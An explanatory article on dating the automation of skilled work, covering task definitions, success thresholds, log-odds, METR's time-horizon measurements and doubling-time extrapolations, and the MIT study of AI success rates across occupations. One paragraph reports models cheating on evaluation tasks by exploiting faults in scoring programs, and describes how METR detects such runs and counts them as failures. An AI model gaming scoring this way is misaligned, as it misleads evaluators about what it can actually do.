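# Dating the automation of skilled work: trends, evidence from AI laboratories, and whether change comes gradually or suddenly

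## What has to be defined before the automation of skilled work can be dated?

The automation of skilled work means having machines do work that people can do only after long training or practice, such as drafting contracts, writing software, keeping a company's accounts or illustrating a book. Calculating machines and typesetting software took over parts of such work in the last century. Large language models can do a much wider range of it. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose or computer code. When connected to other software, they can also carry out long series of steps with little help, and are then usually called agents.

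Economists, AI companies and professional forecasters publish dates by which they expect AI systems to do various kinds of work, and some of these dates are decades apart. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same words for different events. One forecaster may mean the first time a machine drafts a usable contract, and another the year in which most law firms stop paying people to draft them.

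### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a definable result, such as one clause of a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. Much of the research on automation takes its tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current edition has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, each a short description of something people in an occupation do. It covers both physical and desk work.

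The statements are broad. For computer and information research scientists, the entry closest to an AI researcher, the first statement is analysing problems to find solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, objects in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) that almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description. It drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). A rating of 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises and approves the result.

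Testing an AI system on a statement that broad requires a concrete case. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short, self-contained scenarios for each statement and kept those that people with experience in the occupation found realistic. Tests like this leave out some of the work, such as opening files or going back to a colleague with a question.

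Counting the tasks AI can do is not enough to show how a job will change. The usual method is to work out what share of a job's tasks AI can do and treat the job as affected in proportion. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, objects that this treats the tasks as separable, when in most jobs doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. He uses a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and quality grows with the hours a worker can give to the task. Suppose an employee spreads 40 hours evenly over four tasks and each hour adds one point of quality. Output is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. Now a machine takes over one task and does it only half as well, at a quality of 5. The employee can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 11,850. The employee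 has become more productive after losing a quarter of the job's tasks. Whether the employer then wants more such workers or fewer depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI tried the agents of early 2026 on three tasks from their own job. The researcher gives even odds that AI will rebuild an interactive website for an economic model by about the end of 2027, copy a finished article into two publishing systems by mid-2028, and write a newsletter article from supplied data by around the turn of 2029, although the researcher finds writing the article easier than building the website. The researcher still does not expect to lose the job in 2029, because the three tasks are only part of it and people whose tasks are automated move on to work that AI cannot yet do. For instance, if AI prepares better questions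 for a podcast, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups while the guest is talking.

### Capability, deployment and four different dates

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested under stated conditions. Deployment is its regular use for work that somebody pays for or relies on. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, partly to find out whether the two groups disagree about capability or deployment. More than half of the staff think AI will be capable of at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. But the link between the share of their own work that people expect AI to do and the unemployment they expect was similar in both groups. That suggests the groups disagree mainly about capability, although they also do different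 work, which must account for some of the gap.

In an invented example, a small online kitchenware shop adds 400 products a year. An employee writes a description of each from the supplier's data sheet, which takes 20 minutes and costs the shop $10 in wages. A forecast of when AI will do this work could refer to several different dates.

The earliest possible date is that of the first successful demonstration, when someone gives a model a data sheet, tries a few times, and gets a description that the shop could publish without edits. This proves that a model can do the task, but it is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

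A model succeeds reliably when it is right nearly every time, so the definition has to specify a success rate. A shop might accept a model that gets the colour of a tea towel right 95 times in 100, but want 999 in 1,000 for the maximum temperature of a glass dish.

Another possible date is when using the model becomes cheaper than having an employee do the work. Suppose a run of the model costs $0.10 and an employee needs five minutes ($2.50) to check the result. The check catches every error, and the employee rewrites failures from scratch. With a success rate p, the average cost of a description is 0.10 + 2.50 + (1 − p) × 10 dollars. At a success rate of 60%, that is $6.60, less than the $10 it costs for an employee to write one, even though the model fails two times in five. The model breaks even at a success rate of 26%. If checking takes 18 minutes, because the employee has to look up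 every measurement, the break-even point rises to 91%. The cost date can therefore fall well before reliable success or close to it, depending on how easily a person can check the work.

Widespread use, the last of the four, also needs a numerical threshold, such as half of all online shops. Suppose that connecting the model to a shop's product records costs $3,000. At a saving of $3.40 per description, the kitchenware shop would need more than two years to recover that cost, while a retailer with 40,000 new products a year would need about eight days. Mertens and colleagues expect such costs to hold back smaller firms in particular. They add that rules, or difficulty getting the right information to the model, can stop deployment altogether.

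Forecasters often give one of these dates without saying which. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to. That date can come before any demonstration. Their broadest question required machines to work "better and more cheaply" than people, which is a cost date, and they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

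### Quality levels

A success rate is hard to interpret without a definition of success. In the MIT study, people with at least six months' experience in an occupation rated each AI answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. The right-hand column applies this scale to the invented shop.

| Rating | Meaning | A product description at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial or complete rework | Describes a different pan |
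| 4–6 | Useful after edits | Right pan, wrong diameter |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | Correct and dull |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | What the employee usually writes |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | Better than the employee usually writes |

The success rate depends heavily on the score that counts as success. Across all the models in the study, the same answers give a success rate of 60% if the threshold is 7, 49.7% if it is 8, and 27% if it is 9. Forecasters will therefore predict different years depending on which of these rates they extrapolate.

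An average success rate like 60% also doesn't show how success varies between kinds of task. The model might succeed six times in ten on every kind, or always on six kinds and never on the other four. An employer could hand over the six kinds immediately in the second case, but would need someone to check everything in the first. Mertens himself warns against reading the rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate now, in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, a summary on the website of MIT's business school.

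### Log-odds

Because success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, a system's steady improvement appears as an S-shaped curve, with the percentage rising slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. Researchers straighten the curve by converting each rate p into odds, p/(1 − p), which is the number of successes per failure, and then taking the natural logarithm to get the log-odds. A success rate of 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405, while a rate of 50% has log-odds of zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds x back to a rate.

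Suppose that the odds of a publishable product description triple every year, starting from a success rate of 10%.

| Year | Odds (successes : failures) | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 : 3 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 : 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 : 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 5 | 27 : 1 | 3.30 | 96.4% |
| 6 | 81 : 1 | 4.39 | 98.8% |

The log-odds rise by 1.10 every year, but the success rate gains 25 percentage points between years 2 and 3 and fewer than three between years 5 and 6. The gain in percentage points is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is largest at 50%. At this rate, a shop that requires 95% success waits until late in the fifth year, and one that requires 99% waits about a year and a half longer.

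The straight line is an assumption, and it matters most near the top, where forecasters rely on it most. Several curves can fit the middle of the data about equally well but diverge near the top, so the date for 99% is much less certain than the date for 75%. Mertens and colleagues express the same reservation about their own projections, though one alternative curve they tried gave similar results.

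### What "general" capability can mean

Many forecasts give a date for machines that can do more or less everything, rather than for the automation of a particular task. Forecasters define such machines in several ways.

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service where being human is itself a requirement. If each task is automated on a different date, the milestone falls on the last of those dates. However well machines write, it isn't reached until a machine can also wire an old house better and more cheaply than an electrician.

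An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a looser definition, which required machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. It took its list of tasks from O*NET. Under this definition, the hardest tenth of tasks could remain unautomated for decades without delaying the date, and the machines would only have to outperform an ordinary worker and would not have to be cheap.

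Other forecasters restrict the definition to remote jobs, meaning everything a person can do for an employer through a computer and a network connection. This excludes physical work such as house wiring, so the date doesn't depend on better robots. But the definition is also stricter than a list of tasks, because a worker has to notice what needs doing next and remember what a client said months ago.

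The narrowest common definition covers only AI research. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls AI research fully automated if dismissing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. The post concedes that this threshold is arbitrary, and there are natural milestones on either side of it. At "adequacy", machines could make at least some progress without people. Farming has not reached this point, because tractors would stop if all the people left. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, which is roughly the state of chess. The post argues that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, switching definitions can easily double or triple the expected wait.

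AI research is mostly computer work, and remote jobs are part of all work. If the standard of quality and cost stays the same, machines cannot take over every remote job before AI research, or all work before every remote job. The time between these milestones could be short if automated researchers quickly solve the remaining problems, or long because robots would still have to be built.

AI researchers expect the automation of every occupation to come much later than the automation of every task. In the newest round of the survey that Grace and colleagues run, the estimates were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If an occupation is a set of tasks, the two dates should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in all three earlier rounds but do not know the reason. They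 suspect that the framing of the questions causes it, and they also think respondents may associate "occupation" with physical work or actual adoption, despite the instructions. A date for tasks is therefore not comparable with a date for occupations, even when both come from the same survey.

### Gradual and sudden

"Sudden" and "gradual" need a time span and a unit. For a single task, one can call the change sudden if the success rate rises from 10% to 90% within a year, and gradual if it takes several years. For the description-writing model above, this rise takes four years because the odds of success triple each year. For it to take one year, the odds would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

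Mertens and colleagues distinguish two patterns of AI progress across many tasks. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks within a short time. In a rising tide, success rates climb steadily over a wide range of tasks at once, which is the pattern they report for text-based work. The two patterns can occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the addition of large numbers, where models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance rose smoothly. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

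A job may not disappear gradually as its tasks become automatable. Imas imagines that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and still pays the worker's wage. If it is the last task left, the firm saves the whole wage, so it has far more reason to invest. A reader who commented on the essay argued from these incentives, not from observation, that tasks may become automatable one by one for years while the job looks safer than ever, and that the employer may then abolish it almost overnight.

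Sudden change within occupations can still look gradual across a whole economy. If 200 occupations each disappeared within a month, but at dates spread evenly over forty years, national statistics would show a steady decline of five occupations a year. They would show a sudden break only if many occupations disappeared together, which could happen if the same missing ability, such as working unattended for a week without losing track of the task, had been preventing the automation of all of them.

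## How does a trend in task length become a date?

Researchers can express a model's ability to stay on task as a length of time, such as a week, and plot that length against the calendar. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when a model will manage, for example, a month's work.

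The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many copies of a model could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

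### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another needs nine, METR counts six hours, the square root of 4 × 9. Where it has no reliable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

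An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggests this is because agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

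Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. On the log-odds scale, this curve is a straight line:

log-odds of success = s × log₁₀(H / t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon, and s is the success–duration slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall when a task takes a person ten times as long. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero, so the success rate is 50%.

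When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 137 minutes is 5.5 times 25 minutes, so the slope is 1.39 / log₁₀(5.5), or about 1.9. On this curve, GPT-5 succeeds on 87% of 14-minute tasks and 13% of tasks that take a person almost 23 hours.

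These rates are averages. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they were released, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the frontier horizon takes to double. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

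*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several well-known models. The last column below is calculated from its rounded figures.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
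| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

### The task suites and their doubling times

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of these tasks took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure better models.

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

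The new suite changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Higher values for recent models and lower ones for early models make the trend line steeper, so METR found faster growth since 2023 than it had with the old suite. The table gives doubling times in days.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
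|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row could hardly have changed much, because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on fewer models. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The doubling times in the table predate that correction.

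The suite soon became too easy again. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. On 20 November it published a broader set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than anything in the earlier suite, and more are open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though the models do less well on tasks that require judgement.

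### Working out the date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date at which models reach a given task length is

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

The calculation can start from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it (log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8). At 89 days per doubling, this takes 338 days, and the horizon reaches a working month in January 2027. At 131 days per doubling, the date is June 2027, and at 196 days it is February 2028.

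All three dates come from the same measurements. The 196-day rate uses the longest record, but much of that record covers models that could only do tasks taking a few seconds or minutes. The 89-day rate describes recent models better, but a few chance high scores could distort it most easily. The 131-day rate is a compromise, and it is the only recent rate with a published confidence interval.

The starting value is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every 131 days, models reach month-long tasks at the end of July 2026 starting from 66 hours, or in November 2027 starting from 5.3 hours. Those dates are almost 16 months apart, compared with 13 months between the dates for the fastest and slowest doubling times. Starting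 from the fitted line instead of the latest model reduces the effect of one lucky measurement.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. She did not take the exact number literally, but she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

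The formula extends growth at a constant rate, with no ceiling. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Some forecasters expect slower growth. They attribute part of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. AI companies could increase their spending on this tenfold while it was a small part of the cost of training a model, but they cannot keep doing so once it is a large part. If the horizon doubled twice more at 89 days each and then every 196 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in July 2027 instead of January. Growth could also speed up if AI systems made AI research faster.

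### A stricter success rate

An employer may have little use for a model that fails at half of all month-long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of what happens at higher success rates. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and that one failure ruins the whole attempt. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

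chance of success = 2^(−t / H)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for task length gives an 80% horizon of H × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × H, where H is the 50% horizon. For this agent, the 80% horizon is 3.9 hours and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

GPT-5's measured 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, well below the roughly one third that Ord's formula predicts. Large differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length probably explain the gap. GPT-5 always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others, whereas a constant chance of failure per minute would have given it roughly even odds on each. Because some short tasks are unexpectedly hard for the model and some very long ones unexpectedly easy, the average curve is flatter than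 Ord's. On tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 0.1%, whereas METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 gives 13%. Mertens and colleagues found an even flatter slope on ordinary office tasks.

Using the 80% horizon, which is shorter, delays the date by a fixed number of doublings, 1.6 with Ord's ratio and 2.5 with GPT-5's. The table again starts from Opus 4.6 and assumes that the ratio between the horizons stays the same.

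| Doubling time | Month-long task at 50% | At 80%, Ord's ratio | At 80%, GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | January 2028 | May 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2029 | June 2029 |

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For GPT-5, the fitted curve would give a 99% horizon of about half a minute and Ord's formula two minutes, a fourfold difference. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that is right, an employer who needs 99% reliability can use the same doubling time, but the starting value is mostly guesswork.

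### How reliable are the task lengths?

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take at least eight hours, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The latest models' horizons depend heavily on these tasks, because measuring a horizon requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left to set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

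*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. They rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

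If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. The date still changes, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than five months at 131 days per doubling.

An error that grows with task length would also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did assign tasks that way, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's line shows.

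Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed far too few people and drew too many of them from its researchers' peers. METR confirms that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If the group were unusually fast on every task, all horizons would be too short, but the growth rate would not change. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than experts would take at work, because the people it hires do not know the project. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who has worked on the same software for years could do.

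Cheating is a separate problem, because a model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the score. Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 attempts at tasks of some length, and reviewers find that it cheated in ten of them. Counting these as failures lowers its success rate to 50% and its log-odds from 0.41 to zero. If the same shift applies at every length and the curve has GPT-5's slope, the 50% horizon shrinks by 39%. At 131 days per doubling, that delays the forecast date by about three months.

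### Does a doubling always mean the same amount of progress?

METR's logistic curve assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops this assumption. He uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult the tasks are for AI, then relates that difficulty to human time using a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in almost a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

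The recent speed-up looks real on these tasks, because Lee's figures show faster growth after models had crossed most of the easy stretch. Frontier models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, a range that lies mostly in the flat, easy region, and only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase on harder tasks. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time was 4.7 months in the second period, compared with 6.3 months in the first. Fithian's result is more of a problem for the 196-day rate than for the recent one, since part of the long record behind the 196-day rate covers the easy stretch. Forecasters may choose that rate because it seems cautious.

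*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to another benchmark, 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on these tasks, about three times METR's figure. Instead of timing people, the study had four language models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated the times for three of the tasks, and his figures were three to eight times lower. Calibrating the results to his figures shortens the horizons by about the same factors but raises the doubling time only to 5.7 months. Here too, the growth rate depends much less on the human times than the horizon does.

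Similar growth rates on two sets of programming tasks are weak evidence of how long AI's horizon is in other work. METR found exponential trends in several other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, its tasks are tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 paper, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. The January 2027 date therefore applies to month-long tasks like METR's, and the date for less orderly work is likely to be later.

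### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters also extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. The ECI therefore does not depend on how well one group has timed people on a few long tasks. In early 2024 it began to rise roughly twice as fast, a change similar to the fall in METR's doubling time from 196 to 89 days.

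The index does not measure hours or jobs, so a forecaster has to convert its scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days correspond to rises of about 21, 14 and 9 points a year. Naam also reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar internal Anthropic index to estimate that the most capable available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

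Agreement between the index and METR's trend is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely mainly on tasks that are easy to score. WeirdML is also itself one of the benchmarks in the index. The five-point rule comes from models whose horizons METR could measure, so a forecaster who uses it above 16 hours is extrapolating the rule as well as the trend.

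## Do tasks become automatable gradually or suddenly?

A trend in task length gives the date when models reach a chosen success rate on tasks of a chosen length, but it doesn't show how quickly that rate rises. Models' success rate on ten-hour tasks might rise from 10% to 90% within a year or over a decade, and it could reach 50% on the same date in both cases.

Whether automation resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer (the success–duration slope). If the slope is steep, AI nearly always succeeds on short tasks, nearly always fails on long ones, and has mixed results only in a band between them. A better model moves this band towards longer tasks, and success rates on the tasks within it rise quickly. If the slope is shallow, AI has mixed results at almost every length, and a better model raises all the rates a little.

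Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 in their own data on text-based work, and −1.08 when they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes a person ten times as long. If the success rate is 60% on the shorter task, it falls to 53% on the longer one with the first slope and 34% with the second.

METR's curves for single models are steeper still. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. The slope of −1.08 is probably shallower because it comes from a single curve for models of very different ability, which flattens the curve. The table shows success rates under all three slopes for an imaginary model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks.

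| Task length | MIT slope (−0.27) | METR's data, refitted (−1.08) | METR, single models (−2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% | 3% |

If a new model does ten-hour tasks as well as the old one did one-hour tasks, each row takes on the values of the row above it. In the last column, success on ten-hour tasks then jumps from 17% to 60%, while six-minute tasks have little room to improve. In the MIT column, every rate rises by six or seven percentage points.

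### The MIT study

Mertens and colleagues began with 18,786 O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 estimate whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each one takes. About 63% passed, including many that are only partly text-based. GPT-5 then wrote the scenarios, of about 150 words each. The shortest task given as an example in the paper takes five minutes and involves writing out three restaurant bills by hand after the till has broken down, with different taxes on food and alcohol and a half-price starter. In the longest, a training specialist has a week to design a nine-month programme for future managers at a factory.

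The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five models answered each scenario, in at most 700 words. The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online survey platform, and did not tell them that AI had written the answers. They replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks and contradictory responses. According to Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work*, an earlier version of the study had more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks. Half of the ratings are for scenarios that the raters thought would take a person 2.75 hours or less.

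The slope of −0.27 is based on treating an answer as a success if it is usable without edits, meaning a rating of at least 7 out of 9. The slope hardly changes at stricter standards, at −0.26 for answers at least as good as an average worker's and −0.21 for answers better than an average worker's. When the researchers controlled for the rater's background, the occupation and the model, they got slopes between −0.17 and −0.25.

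Newer models did better at all lengths. Among the best models of each period, success on tasks that take a person 90 minutes rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The slope was nearly the same for models from 2023 and 2024 (−0.27) as for those from 2025 (−0.28), so the whole curve had moved up without getting steeper. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had a much larger advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long ones.

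A shallow slope also means that short tasks are not safe to hand over. Throughout the period, the best models succeeded less than 80% of the time on tasks longer than about five minutes.

### Differences between kinds of work

The researchers repeated the analysis for each of O*NET's 22 job families. The table shows nine of them. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the slope, and the true slope should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

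| Job family | Success rate | Average task length (hours) | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports, media | 57.4% | 14.1 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
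| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07 | 0.20 |

In half of the families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. More than 5,000 ratings put the slope for healthcare practitioners close to zero, but the legal estimate comes from only 600 ratings and is compatible with a slope of −0.27. Legal work also had the lowest success rate of any family. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69%, but the study covers only the parts of that work that a person can do in writing.

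The computer and mathematical job family is the closest to METR's tasks, and its slope is −0.29, almost the same as in the whole sample. The two studies' results therefore can't differ only because one study covered programmers and the other covered everybody.

### The same progress as a doubling time and a halving time

From the rise in success rates, Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. They also report that the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. These figures sound like very different speeds, but they come from the same fitted curve:

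log-odds of success = a + g × years + s × log₁₀(t)

Here a is a constant, t is the time the task takes a person, s is the slope, and g is the yearly gain in log-odds. For the best models of each period, the study's estimates are s = −0.308 and g = 0.411. Doubling the task length costs |s| × log₁₀(2) in log-odds, and g is the yearly gain that makes up for it, so

doubling time = |s| × log₁₀(2) / g

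With the study's estimates, this is 0.308 × 0.301 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. The failure rate shrinks at a yearly rate of g × p, where p is the success rate, so it takes about 0.693 / (g × p) years to halve. For mid-2025, the curve gives a success rate of roughly 61% on 24-hour tasks and 77% on five-minute tasks. At those rates, the failure rate takes 2.8 years to halve on the 24-hour tasks and 2.2 years on the five-minute tasks.

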